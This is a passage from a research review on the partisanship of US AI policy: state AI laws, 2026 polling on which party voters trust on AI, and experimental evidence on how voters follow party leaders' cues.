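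The bill's Republican sponsor then emphasised a different complaint, that nobody could see how much weight the software gave to each factor. A committee narrowly approved the bill. Legislators later removed the requirement to prove that the software was unbiased but kept the public's right to inspect documents about it, with no exception for trade secrets. Jacobson and colleagues report that Idaho's Republican-dominated legislature passed this version unanimously.

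The bill succeeded partly because it was reframed and partly because it had industry support. The head of the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, helped draft it and testified for it. These companies depend on defendants needing bail, so software that helped courts release people without bail threatened their business. Republicans could support the bill without opposing industry as a whole.

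In 2019 Illinois passed a law, with support from both parties, that required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. In 2021 legislators considered an amendment that would require employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires to the state if they relied on AI alone to decide whom to interview in person. The amendment contained no enforcement provisions, and one Republican representative argued for it, but a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it.

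Jacobson and colleagues suspect that the earlier agreement was partly a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans may have accepted a notice requirement because it implicitly approved the use of AI in hiring, or because it might prevent stricter rules. Democrats may have seen it as a first step towards stricter rules.

Colorado's 2021 debate was the most partisan of the set. The bill required insurers to test for and report discrimination in how they used data and algorithms to set prices. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed it or demanded major changes, and twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified. The bill passed on a party-line vote.

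The next year Colorado passed a law that paused purchases of facial recognition technology by police and public schools and set rules for its use. Legislators discussed racial discrimination as one of several problems. Six academics testified, all in favour, and only two witnesses opposed the bill. Republicans split, and some who had spoken against the insurance bill voted for this one.

The two Colorado laws show that stricter regulation is not always more partisan. The pause on buying facial recognition was a stronger measure than the testing and reporting required of insurers, but it drew more Republican votes. One likely reason is that it restricted public agencies, while the insurance law restricted private companies. Insurers were also well organised, and the makers of facial recognition had little experience of lobbying.

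The votes were more partisan when racial bias was the main problem discussed, but these cases can't show how much the choice of problem mattered by itself, because the bills' requirements changed too. Idaho legislators stopped talking about bias and also dropped a demanding legal requirement. Illinois legislators replaced a duty to notify applicants with a duty to report data to the state. A stronger test would give legislators the same bill with different descriptions of the problem it was meant to solve.

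Only about 2% of the legislators contacted took part in the survey, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. Republicans made up 65% of the sample but 54% of all state legislators. The sample included only about 43 Democrats, so the 67% figure has a margin of error of about 14 points. No one from California or Texas responded.

Jacobson and colleagues chose only bills that became law, which excluded any that failed because the parties split over them. Their cases may therefore make early AI policy look more bipartisan than it was. None of the four laws dealt with a loss of human control over AI. All the paper's evidence predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which made AI familiar to far more people. Jacobson and colleagues argue that cooperation has become harder since then, as AI has become tied to issues the parties own and companies have learned to lobby.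 That is plausible, but their survey and cases end too early to test it.

### Who owns AI

Two polls in September 2026 gave conflicting results on which party had the advantage on AI. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported on a New York Times/Siena poll in which 42% of voters trusted Republicans more to handle AI and 40% trusted Democrats more, a difference within the margin of error. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* (2026) reported a "significant advantage" for the Democrats, but the public summary didn't give its size.

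Later polls also favoured the Democrats, who led by 13 points in Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) and by nine in Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026). The table shows the polls that published figures, with YouGov's survey from the previous December for comparison.

| Poll | Date | Respondents | Democrats | Republicans | Chose neither party |
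|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 23–26 December 2025 | Adult citizens | 18% | 20% | 63% |
| Times/Siena, from Rothschild | Published 15 September 2026 | Voters | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 29 September 2026 | Registered voters | 42% | 29% | 29% |
| Navigator Research | 1–5 October 2026 | Americans | 32% | 23% | 44% |

Timing could explain part of the difference between the two polls. Rasmussen began interviewing on 16 September, the day after the Times/Siena poll came out. At the time, warnings about disastrous AI capabilities were in the news, and Trump was attacking the people he called doomers. But if a few days of news can turn a small Republican lead into a clear Democratic one, voters do not yet have the lasting belief that ownership requires.

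Differences in who was polled are a less convincing explanation. Rasmussen surveyed 1,074 likely voters, a narrower group than all registered voters. But the Times/Siena sample did not especially favor Republicans, since Democrats led on every other issue in that poll, including by 7 points on the economy and 10 on the deficit. AI was the Republicans' best issue there but one of the Democrats' better issues in the Quinnipiac poll.

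Wording affects how many people choose a party. YouGov offered "both about the same" and "not sure" as answers, and 38% named a party, the lowest share for any of the 27 issues in the survey. Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when people volunteered it, and 71% named a party. In the Times/Siena poll, 82% did. When a poll makes it harder to avoid choosing, people without a view may name the party they generally prefer, or guess.

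Wording does not fully explain why Republicans were ahead in the Times/Siena poll. Democrats led on other issues, so respondents who fell back on a general party preference should have favored them. Chance may have contributed, since sampling error alone could easily make the gap between the parties differ by 8 points across two polls of about a thousand people each. But a two-point Republican lead and a 13-point Democratic one are 15 points apart, so some of the conflict remains unexplained.

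The Times/Siena results also varied widely by age and sex. Republicans led on AI by 15 points among voters aged 45 to 64 but trailed by 32 among those under 30. They led by 14 points among men and trailed by 6 among women. A poll that included slightly too many people from one of these groups could show a different party ahead.

The Democrats' advantage in the later polls may have little to do with AI. Voters in the Quinnipiac poll preferred a Democratic House by 51% to 39%, a 12-point lead, and the party's lead on AI was almost the same at 13 points. Democrats were also gaining on other issues. Beaumont and Sanders (2026) reported in *Voters favor Democrats on key issues but lack faith in either party* that the parties were about even on the cost of living in February, but Democrats led by 38% to 27% by the autumn. If an advantage comes from discontent with the party in power, Petrocik and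 his co-authors would expect it to shift to the other party when conditions change.

Throughout the year, an unusually large share of people trusted neither party on AI. An NBC News survey of 1,000 registered voters found this in late February and early March (The Washington Times, 2026). A Fox News poll in the spring found voters closely divided between the parties. In October, 44% of Navigator's respondents still trusted neither party on AI or were unsure, compared with 26% on jobs and the economy and 20% on immigration.

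By Egan's definition, neither party owned AI in the autumn of 2026. A party also had little to gain yet from owning it. In a survey that Puck (2026) published in July, 2% of voters named AI as the country's biggest issue and another 2% named it as the second biggest. On Petrocik's theory, a good reputation on an issue wins few votes until a campaign can make people think about that issue when they vote.

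Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* that some Democrats hope to own the AI issue in the 2028 presidential race. If Egan is right about where ownership comes from, campaign messages alone will not be enough. Voters would also need to see the party prioritize AI over other business when it has power.

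## How voters take positions from party leaders

Most people never read a bill or watch a hearing, so they learn a party's position from a headline, a short video or a friend, if they learn it at all. Some who learn it ignore it. Political scientists usually explain these differences with a model from Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). Later experiments have tested how far voters follow their leaders and why.

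### Receiving a message and accepting it

Zaller called his account the receive-accept-sample model. Its basic unit is the "consideration". The book's third chapter, *How citizens acquire information and convert it into public opinion*, defines this as any reason that might lead someone to decide an issue one way or the other. The possibility of terrorists using AI to design a weapon is a consideration in favour of regulating AI. "My senator is against this" is also a consideration, although it contains no information about AI.

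To take up a leader's message, a person must first receive it, which means coming across it and understanding it, and then accept it, which means adopting it as a reason of their own. People who pay close attention to politics, whom Zaller calls politically aware, receive more messages than others. People tend to resist messages that conflict with their predispositions, the values and loyalties they already hold, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict. For example, a Republican who doesn't know that a senator is a Democrat has no reason to be on guard. Masaryk University's *John Zaller's RAS Model* reproduces the four axioms of Zaller's book, which include this condition.

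The last part of the model, sampling, concerns what people tell pollsters. Zaller doubted that most people have a finished opinion to report. He argued that they average the considerations that come to mind when they are asked, and that recent ones come to mind most easily.

For a single message, the model reduces to a short formula:

chance of changing opinion = chance of receiving the message × chance of accepting it once received

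Political awareness makes people more likely to receive a message, but less likely to accept it if it conflicts with their predispositions. *The RAS Model*, a Canadian test of Zaller's theory, identifies this joint effect of awareness and predispositions on acceptance as one of his two main contributions.

The invented numbers below follow these assumptions. They describe how voters respond to leaders' messages about a rule requiring safety tests for AI systems.

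| Political awareness | Receives a given message | Accepts it if it comes from their own party | Accepts it if it comes from the other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 80% | 70% |
| Middle | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| High | 90% | 80% | 10% |

Suppose only Democratic leaders speak, and they favour the rule. The share of Republicans who come to accept the message is the chance of receiving it multiplied by the chance of accepting it once received. That share is 0.2 × 0.7 = 14% among Republicans with low awareness, 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% in the middle group and 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% among the most aware. The middle group moves furthest because its members hear enough about politics to receive the message but often miss its conflict with their own loyalties.

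### When leaders agree and when they divide

If the leaders of both parties call for the rule and nobody prominent opposes it, all voters can hear the message from their own side. If nobody had an opinion beforehand, support reaches 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% among the least aware voters, 40% in the middle group and 72% among the most aware. Democrats and Republicans move together, and the most aware move furthest. Zaller named this the mainstream effect.

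Now suppose that Democratic leaders favour the rule and Republican leaders oppose it. Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, extended the model to two opposing messages, and this example uses a simplified version. A highly aware Democrat has a 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% chance of accepting the Democratic message and a 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% chance of accepting the Republican one. If the two chances are independent, about 6% of such Democrats accept both messages, and the example assumes that half of them favour the rule and half oppose it. Overall, 69% of highly aware Democrats favour the rule, 6% oppose it and 25% have no opinion. The percentages for and against are reversed among highly aware Republicans.

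| Political awareness | Support in each party when leaders agree | Democratic support when leaders divide | Republican support when leaders divide | Partisan gap when leaders divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16% | 15% | 13% | 2 points |
| Middle | 40% | 36% | 16% | 20 points |
| High | 72% | 69% | 6% | 63 points |

Zaller called this second pattern the polarization effect, although it requires only that opinion divide along existing lines, which may just be sorting. The least aware voters hardly divide at all, because they hear little from either side and often don't notice who said what they do hear.

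Zaller's data, presented in an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, show how American opinion on the Vietnam War split. In 1964, support for the war rose with political awareness among both hawks and doves. By 1970, after leaders had divided over the war, the most aware hawks and doves were far apart in their support for it. Hawks and doves differed in their attitudes to military force, but not necessarily in party, so Zaller's model can apply to any predisposition that people connect with a message.

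President Nixon's wage and price controls of 1971 are a standard example of voters following a party leader, but they do not fully isolate the leader's influence. In *The mainstream and polarization effects*, another chapter of the 1992 book, Zaller notes that commentators across the political spectrum immediately hailed the decision. Republicans who changed their minds were therefore following their president while hearing little criticism of the controls from others.

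The model also fits the 2008 survey in which Zaller found that well-informed voters' views on Iraq and global warming went together. Across eight issues, the more party members knew about politics, the more consistently liberal or conservative their views were.

Surveys like this cannot show that well-informed people were following leaders. Zaller acknowledges that these people might have thought the issues through for themselves and reached similar conclusions from similar values. Reviewing the book twenty years later, the political scientist Cindy Kam pointed to evidence that citizens can process political messages actively rather than just absorb them. Zaller replied that he had never denied this, and had only questioned how often people do so in politics.

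Researchers can separate following a party from independent thought by deciding at random who sees a party cue. Because everyone in the group shown the cue receives it, these experiments measure only whether people accept the cue, not how many would normally hear it. If a cue moves opinion by 10 points in a survey, but only half the public would have heard it otherwise, we would expect it to move public opinion by about 5 points, other things being equal.

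### Shortcuts and loyalty

Zaller's model describes who follows party leaders better than it explains why they do. Political scientists have two main explanations.

The shortcut explanation is that voters use party cues in place of information they lack. Someone who usually agrees with Democrats and learns that Democrats favour a bill can reasonably guess, without reading it, that they would favour it too. If this explanation is right, cues should matter most to people who know little and on issues that few understand, and they should lose influence as people learn what a policy does. Voters should also be willing to learn from the other party's position, since it is informative too.

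According to the loyalty explanation, a party is a group people belong to, somewhat like a religion or a football club, and supporting its position is part of being a member. If so, cues should have the most influence on people who identify strongly with the party, and they should still work when people have the details in front of them. Well-informed people might even be better at finding reasons to agree with their side.

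The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen tested party loyalty in *Party over Policy* (2003), which reports four studies with university students. Liberal and conservative students read about either a very generous welfare programme or a very harsh one. Among students who weren't told what the parties thought, liberals preferred the generous programme and conservatives the harsh one. Other students learned which party supported the programme they read about, and their opinions depended almost entirely on that. Liberals supported the harsh programme if Democrats backed it, and conservatives supported the generous one if Republicans did.

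The cue had this effect even though the students had the details of the policy, and even when they were thinking carefully, which is hard to explain if a cue only substitutes for information. They denied that their party had influenced them, although they expected other people, especially their opponents, to be influenced by theirs. But Cohen's last study found that the cue worked partly by changing what students assumed the programme would do and what moral values it expressed. A student who reasons that Democrats would not back a cruel programme, and so reads its terms more kindly, is drawing an inference from the cue, though loyalty may make that inference too easy.

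Students are also an unusual group, and the parties had clear reputations on welfare in the late twentieth century. *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus 2013) used a broader American sample. Its two experiments concerned drilling for oil and gas and a bill to give legal status to some immigrants who had arrived as children. They varied the strength of the arguments for each side, whether respondents learned the parties' positions, and whether they read that the parties were close together or far apart.

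When the parties seemed close together, respondents tended to support the side with the stronger argument, even if their own party had endorsed the other. When the parties seemed far apart, respondents followed their party whether its argument was strong or weak, and were more confident in the opinions they formed. Druckman and his co-authors attribute the change to loyalty, because a description of conflict reminds people which side they are on. The shortcut explanation could account for some of it, since people can infer more about a policy from a party's endorsement when the parties have little in common. It less easily explains why respondents felt more confident after giving less weight to the arguments.

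On either reading, the effect of a cue depends on what voters believe about the parties in general. A senator's remark about AI would change fewer voters' opinions if they thought the parties broadly agreed on the subject than if they had just read that the parties were sharply divided over it.

### Following a leader in either direction

Partisans usually agree with their leaders' values, so a Republican who supports a conservative policy backed by a Republican leader may be following the leader or may simply be conservative. Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope separated these two explanations in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019) by using ten issues on which Donald Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions, including the minimum wage, taxes, guns and health care. They could truthfully tell some respondents that Trump supported the liberal policy and others that he supported the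 conservative one. A control group was not told Trump's position.

Many Republicans moved in whichever direction Trump did. The most likely to follow him were people who knew little about politics, strong Republicans, those who approved of him and those who called themselves conservatives. The shortcut explanation predicts that people with little knowledge would follow him, and the loyalty explanation predicts that strong Republicans would. Self-described conservatives accepted liberal policies when Trump endorsed them, which is the finding hardest to reconcile with the view that voters start from principles. Barber and Pope conclude that group loyalty motivates opinion more than ideology does.

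The result for people with little knowledge is compatible with Zaller's model, in which the most aware people divide most. People who rarely follow politics seldom hear what a president thinks about the minimum wage, but Barber and Pope told them. These respondents then had few other considerations to weigh against the cue. Aware Republicans had already formed a view, in many cases after years of listening to Republican leaders.

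An experiment on candidates favours the shortcut explanation more clearly. *How much is a Trump endorsement worth* (2025) surveyed likely voters in Georgia's 2022 Republican primary and told a random group whom Trump had endorsed in five statewide races. His endorsement had a substantial effect in obscure contests, such as the one for insurance commissioner, but none in the best-known race, for governor. Endorsements are more useful to voters in a primary because all the candidates share a party label. If voters followed Trump only out of loyalty, his endorsement should also have helped his candidate for governor. However, many voters probably already knew his choice in that race, in which case telling them again would have had little effect under either explanation.

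### What voters would pay to follow a cue

These experiments show that a cue can change opinion, but they don't measure how large a drawback it can outweigh. In October 2025, the polling firm Public First tried to measure this for Politico by showing 2,051 American adults pairs of imaginary bills (Newsmax, 2025). Each description listed only the bill's measurable effects, such as a change in taxes, jobs or grocery prices, and whether Trump, Republican lawmakers or Democrats supported or opposed it. The pollsters varied these features at random, which let them work out how large a tax increase would cancel the appeal of an endorsement.

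| Voters | Endorsement | Monthly tax change at which it is cancelled out |
|---|---|---|
| Trump voters | Trump supports the bill | Increase of about $65 |
| Trump voters | Republicans support it, without Trump | Increase of $27 |
| Harris voters | Democrats support the bill | Increase of $61 |
| Harris voters | Trump supports the bill | Cut of $33 |

Trump's support for a bill was worth about $780 a year to the typical Trump voter, more than twice as much as support from other Republicans. The typical Trump voter would also have turned down a tax cut if Trump and the party opposed it, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Trump supporters willing to take tax hit for MAGA-endorsed policy, poll finds* (2025). As president, Trump can therefore send voters a much stronger cue than the rest of his party can.

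Trump voters would pay $65 for a bill that Trump supports, and the comparable figure for Harris voters is $61. Newsmax presents the results as evidence that Republicans are almost twice as committed as Democrats, but it compares the $65 with the $33 that Harris voters would forgo to stop a bill.

The dollar amounts also don't measure loyalty alone. Public First deliberately gave the bills no content beyond their listed effects. Its pollster Seb Wride explained that once a politician has announced a real policy, support for it is hard to separate from support for the politician. But without that content, a Trump voter could reasonably assume that a bill Trump supported had other benefits, perhaps on immigration or crime, and would be using his endorsement as a shortcut. The amounts were also hypothetical, and people may be more willing to pay $65 in a survey than in actual taxes.

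### When parties reverse themselves

Researchers rarely see a party change its position suddenly, and when they do, they usually haven't surveyed its supporters beforehand. Slothuus and Bisgaard (2021), in *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World*, surveyed a party's supporters before such a change in Denmark. They interviewed the same people five times in 2010 and 2011, after the financial crisis, hoping that parties would announce dramatic changes to the welfare state.

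Major parties, including the prime minister's, reversed their positions on two welfare programmes. They first proposed to cut a widely used unemployment insurance programme by half, and later to abolish a popular early retirement scheme. Both announcements surprised political observers. Slothuus and Bisgaard compared the change in opinion among these parties' supporters with the change among similar people whose parties had not reversed. On both issues, support for the proposal rose by around 15 points more among supporters of the parties that had reversed, and they attributed this difference to the reversal. In one case, the surveys before and after the announcement were less than two months apart, which leaves little time for other events to have caused the shift.

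This is strong evidence that leaders can change opinion. Supporters had opposed the cuts and many then came to favour them, so the parties were not just following their own voters. Zaller's worry that leaders choose cues by guessing what the public wants therefore applies less here than usual. The policies also affected people's incomes and retirement, so voters had good reason to pay attention and judge for themselves.

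The Danish reversals do not isolate the effect of the cue as well as an experiment would. Real parties give reasons when they change course, and supporters may have found those reasons convincing in a bad economy. The 15 points include any effect of those reasons, along with that of weeks of news coverage and conversation. In their simple forms, the shortcut explanation predicts that the least informed supporters will move most, and the loyalty explanation predicts that the most attached will. But Slothuus and Bisgaard found few differences in how a party's supporters responded.

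The size of the shift is surprising given Zaller's formula, because not everyone can have received the message, yet opinion moved at least as much as in many experiments. The most likely reason is that Danes could hardly avoid hearing about the reforms repeatedly in those months, whereas a survey respondent reads a cue once.

### How long the effect lasts

In most experiments, people give their opinion within minutes of seeing the cue. On Zaller's account, the cue might affect their answers only because it is the most recent consideration in their minds, and their opinions would return to what they were once they had thought about something else.

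Tappin and Hewitt, in *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, tested whether party leaders' influence lasts by surveying people twice, three days apart. They recruited American adults online in January 2021, and 773 completed both surveys. The questions covered taxing online purchases, pensions for retired government workers, congressional audits of the central bank, foreign aid and single-payer health care, in which the government pays for everyone's treatment. For each issue, a random group saw the positions of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, who disagreed on all five. Seeing these positions moved people about half a point towards their own party's leader on a seven-point scale.

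About half of that effect remained three days later. The estimate was 48%, with a wide 95% interval from 10% to 84%. To check whether people were just repeating their earlier answers, Tappin and Hewitt didn't ask some respondents for their opinions in the first survey. The effect in that group three days later was at least as large, so some of the cue's influence had evidently lasted.

The effect of a single party cue may last for some days and then fade. Alexander Coppock repeated an older experiment on party cues and found that the effect had vanished when he asked participants again after ten days. The initial effect was small, at 0.13 standard deviations. Unlike his experiment, Tappin and Hewitt's included photographs of the leaders, and they had picked issues on which earlier research had found sizeable effects. By contrast, newspaper opinion articles in a study by Coppock and two colleagues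 kept about half of their effect for up to a month.

This evidence suggests that a single remark about AI by a politician would have little effect on polls a few weeks later. But cues are easy to repeat, and people receive them without effort, whereas they have to choose to read an article. Partisan media and social networks can renew the effect before it fades.

Even a lasting change in opinion may have little effect on votes. Lenz's panel studies found that partisans adopt their leaders' positions but give them little weight when voting. Zaller sums this up as "They parrot the party line, but do not vote it." He suggests that many people support their allies' causes in words only, in exchange for support on the few issues they care about.

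### Out-party cues

Voters also hear from politicians they dislike. In the basic version of Zaller's model, a person who rejects a message keeps their existing view, so messages from these politicians can do little to reduce support for the policies they favor. But cues from the opposing party can push people toward the opposite position. The model can account for this only if "the Democrats want this" is treated as a consideration in its own right, which a Republican stores as a reason against the policy.

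Ordinary Democrats and Republicans once held similar views on climate change, then moved far apart. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula argue that cues from Democratic politicians helped to make Republican voters sceptical. *Party Cues in the News* measured which party's politicians appeared in decades of American news coverage of climate change. Democrats who were worried about the climate appeared often, and increases in coverage of Democratic cues tended to come before increases in Republican scepticism. The usual explanation is that Republican politicians and industry-funded groups taught Republican voters to doubt the science, but Republican politicians who doubted it were much less prominent in the news than that explanation would require.

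Timing alone cannot show that Democratic leaders' statements made Republican voters more sceptical about climate change. Democrats may have spoken more when climate legislation was approaching, and the legislation itself could have alarmed Republican voters. Merkley and Stecula therefore added an experiment, in which Republicans who saw cues from Democratic politicians became more sceptical. Together, the timing and the experiment are good evidence that Democratic leaders contributed to the division while trying to build support. Republican leaders and media may also have mattered, since people who watched mostly conservative outlets heard a different mix of voices from the one in the mainstream press.

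The same may apply to any cause with champions in only one party. If Democratic leaders spoke often about the dangers of AI and Republican leaders said nothing, Republican voters could still learn from the news that concern about AI was a Democratic position.

### Whether in-party or out-party cues matter more

Many experiments can't show whether voters are following their own party's leader or reacting against the other party's, because they present both parties' positions together. Tappin and Hewitt, for example, always showed Trump's view next to Obama's, so a Republican who changed position could have been doing either.

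Experiments that test the influence of a voter's own party leaders separately from that of the other party's have produced conflicting results. Stephen Nicholson's *Polarizing Cues* (2012), the study that Coppock later repeated, found that people moved away from positions taken by the other party's leader but did not move significantly towards those of their own. Mischiefs of Faction's *Are voters' preferences over stimulus checks driven by party loyalty* reports a similar pattern in a survey experiment on pandemic relief payments. Strong Republicans liked a bill less when Democrats endorsed it than when nobody did. When Trump and congressional Democrats both endorsed a larger payment, Republican support was much closer to its level when only Democrats endorsed it than to its level when only Trump did.

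In Public First's poll, cues from voters' own party had more effect than cues from the other party. Harris voters valued Democrats' support for a bill at $61 a month and Trump's at minus $33, so the Democratic cue had almost twice the effect. Trump voters were largely unmoved by Democratic endorsements, according to Particle.news' summary of the poll, *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes*. This is hard to reconcile with the survey on relief payments, where Democratic endorsements clearly put Republicans off. One difference is that the relief bill was a real dispute, in which Republicans could guess what Democrats wanted, while Public First's bills were abstract. The relief survey also took place when many Republicans were unhappy with Trump, which may have weakened the effect of his endorsement.

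Endorsements can lose candidates more support than they win. *The Causal Effects of a Trump Endorsement on Voter Preferences*, by Blatte, Piccoli and Zachem, found suggestive evidence that Trump's support makes people less likely to vote for a hypothetical Republican in a general election. A Politico poll in May 2026 found that in the closest races, backing from many prominent politicians and interest groups could provoke a backlash far larger than any gain (Political Wire, *Trump’s Endorsement Can Backfire in Swing Districts*, 2026). These studies concern candidates, whom voters already connect with a party, and a backlash against a candidate doesn't necessarily extend to a policy.

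Cues from a voter's own party probably matter more than cues from opposing parties when the voter's own leaders have taken a clear position. In the Danish reversals and the experiments with Trump's liberal positions, people abandoned views they would otherwise have held, a larger effect than most studies of out-party cues have found. Out-party cues matter most when the voter's own leaders are silent or little noticed, as Republicans were in much of the climate coverage, or when a widely disliked figure takes up the cause.

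A single leader's statement widens the partisan gap by moving the two parties' voters in opposite directions. If a president endorses a rule that both parties' voters had supported equally, and support then rises by 8 points in the president's party and falls by 8 points in the other, the parties end up 16 points apart. Some of the other party's voters would then reward their leaders for opposing the rule.

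## What weakens a party cue

Party cues change many people's opinions on some issues and very few on others. In *Estimating the Between-Issue Variation in Party Elite Cue Effects*, Tappin (2023) reanalyzed earlier data and ran a new survey experiment on 34 American policy issues to estimate how much a cue's effect depends on the issue alone. The variation between issues was plausibly between one-third and two-thirds as large as the variation among existing studies. Two researchers could therefore run the same experiment on different issues and reach different conclusions about how closely voters follow their leaders. An experiment on welfare or oil drilling is a poor guide to AI unless the issues are alike in the ways that make a cue strong or weak.

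### What people know about the policy

John Bullock's experiments, published in 2011, support the shortcut explanation's prediction that information weakens party cues. *Information and Issue Constraints on Party Cues* (Chong and Mullinix, 2019) reports Bullock's finding that when people read an extensive description of a policy, its details appeared to affect their opinions more than party cues did.

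In Chong and Mullinix's experiment on preschool funding, unemployment benefits and the choice between a sales tax and an income tax, information did most to reduce reliance on the party when it showed who would gain or lose from a policy and what values were at stake. Cues had less influence on unemployment benefits, because both parties' supporters could easily tell that cutting them was the conservative position. Republicans found the preschool policy harder to place, and the LSE summary explains that they supported whichever side their party endorsed until they learned which groups and values each side served.

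People who know more about a policy may also think harder about it, so older studies had trouble separating the effects of knowledge and effort. Tappin and McKay tested the two separately in two large experiments with American adults. Some participants received factual details about a policy, and others had to put more mental effort into answering. Only the details weakened party cues. This fits Cohen's finding that students followed their party even when they thought carefully. The result also suggests that asking voters to reflect on a bill will do little to weaken a party cue if all they know about the bill is who supports it.

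*Policy over party* (2026), a summary by the NOMIS Foundation, which supports McKay's research, reports that the effect of information varied by issue. It adds that some people may read policy details for signs of which position suits their social group. If so, information could weaken a cue without narrowing the partisan gap. For example, a Republican who reads that a bill would create a new federal agency may oppose it without being told either party's position.

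Arguments against a leader's position seem to work differently from neutral details. In September 2021, Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand surveyed more than 5,000 Republicans who had voted for Trump and Democrats who had voted for Biden in 2020. Each gave opinions on five of 24 issues after seeing their leader's position, a message arguing against it, both or neither. One message, described in MIT IDE's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, cited a Senate report that waterboarding rarely produced reliable intelligence. It persuaded Trump voters about as well whether or not they also read that Trump had endorsed such techniques. *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023) reports the same pattern across 48 messages, although the leaders' positions often changed opinion more than the messages did.

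An opposing argument can offset part of a party cue's effect without weakening the cue itself. Suppose, for illustration, that a cue raises support by 10 points and an opposing argument lowers it by 6. If neither changes the other's effect, people who see both end up 4 points more supportive, and the cue still adds 10 points compared with seeing the argument alone.

In Tappin and McKay's experiments, by contrast, information weakened the influence of the cue itself, probably because people learned from the policy details what they would otherwise have guessed from the party's endorsement. Most people already know roughly what waterboarding is, so an argument against it gives them a new reason to object but does not replace a guess.

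### How much people care about the issue

People may resist a cue on an issue that matters to them personally. Barber and Pope (2023) tested this in *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, which extended their earlier experiment on Trump's liberal and conservative positions. In the weeks before the November 2018 election, they asked 978 people how much they cared about each of 20 issues. They waited until after the election to ask the same people whether they supported a policy on each issue, which made the importance questions less likely to affect these answers. For each policy question, they randomly chose whether to say that Trump took a liberal position, say that he took a conservative one, or leave him out.

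Barber and Pope scored support for the liberal position as 1, opposition as −1 and "don't know" as 0. The table shows how far each cue moved Republicans compared with no cue.

| Trump's stated position | Republicans who cared "not at all" | Republicans who cared "very much" |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 0.32 in the liberal direction | 0.22 in the liberal direction |
| Conservative | 0.06 in the conservative direction | 0.18 in the conservative direction |

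Caring about an issue weakened the liberal cue's effect on Republicans by about 30%. The remaining effect of 0.22 was still considerable, equivalent to 11 in every 100 Republicans switching from opposing a liberal policy to supporting it. The conservative cue was about three times as strong among Republicans who cared very much as among those who did not care at all. Caring about an issue therefore made Republicans more resistant to their leader's cue only when the leader took a position unusual for the party.

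These estimates are imprecise. Only 3% of importance ratings were "not at all", and the 95% intervals for the liberal cue overlap (0.17 to 0.46 for those who cared least, 0.13 to 0.31 for those who cared most). Barber and Pope also tested only one leader, and say a Democratic equivalent of Trump would allow a more complete test.

Personal importance differs from salience. When Barber and Pope replaced each person's own rating of an issue's importance with the public's average rating, they found that the average had no effect on how people responded to cues. A voter may still take the party's word on an issue that is constantly in the news if it doesn't matter much to them personally.

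### Positions that supporters dislike or do not expect

Leaders have a harder time winning support for a proposal that is far from what their supporters want. In survey experiments reported in *The Scope of Partisan Influence on Policy Opinion*, Peterson (2019) found that an endorsement from politicians of a person's own party modestly increased support for a proposal, but distance from supporters' initial views reduced it by more.

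Cues also failed to move supporters' underlying preferences closer to the policy. A voter who wants a 20% tax rate might accept a bill setting it at 35% because their party endorses it, but would still choose 20% if asked to name a rate. Such support could disappear if someone proposed a lower rate.

Voters may also be less willing to follow a party if they doubt its motives. Robison found in *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* that cues had less influence when people learned that the party had taken its position because of lobbying and campaign donations.

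Some cues are surprising, as when a Republican agrees with a Democrat. These are hard to study in ordinary conversation because a person's party and opinions usually go together. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, separated party from opinion with an AI chatbot. In September 2025, 1,983 American adults who identified with one of the two parties each chose an issue that mattered to them and wrote down their position. They then had a short conversation with a chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them.

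People who talked to a chatbot from the other party that agreed with them became warmer toward that party. The gap between their warmth toward the two parties shrank by 11% of its original average, compared with people whose chatbot shared both their party and their opinion. A chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them reduced the gap by 7%, mainly by making them cooler toward their own side. Participants also changed their beliefs about how far each party was from their own position, but not the position itself.

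That last result is weak evidence about leaders' influence, because a chatbot with a party label has none of a president's standing and participants had just written out their views on an issue they had chosen themselves. The experiment is more informative about how people judge where the parties stand. Druckman and his co-authors found that respondents paid more attention to arguments when they thought the parties were close together, so hearing agreement from the other side might weaken later cues.

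A single conversation would probably not be enough to weaken a party cue. When 1,627 participants answered a second survey at least four weeks later, only one effect remained. People who had heard disagreement from their own side still thought their party was further from them on the issue.

### Cues in real news and real debates

A survey experiment usually states the party's position plainly, whereas a news story may mention it only in passing among many details. Skytte (2025), in *The effect of real-news party cues*, compared 70 real articles about political proposals with versions that had the party cues removed. Across representative samples totalling 12,177 Americans, the cues had mostly modest effects on opinion. The experiment measured the added effect of the cues in one story on people who may already know where the parties stand. Months of similar stories could have a larger effect.

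In *Do Party Cues Matter in Real-World News?*, Osmundsen proposed a similar experiment with 80 Associated Press articles. He noted that a cue's effect also depends on whether the story reports interest groups' positions, how difficult the issue is and how far apart the parties' leaders are.

Nordø (2021), in *Do Voters Follow?*, surveyed the same 892 Norwegian voters four times throughout the debate over the government's attempt to ban street begging, an issue that had received little attention before. Parliament allowed local bans in 2014, and in January 2015 the government proposed a national ban that would also punish people who helped organised beggars. Many critics thought this would punish Norwegians who gave beggars money, food or shelter.

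Nordø measured support for prohibiting begging on a scale from 0 to 1 and grouped people by how they had voted in 2013.

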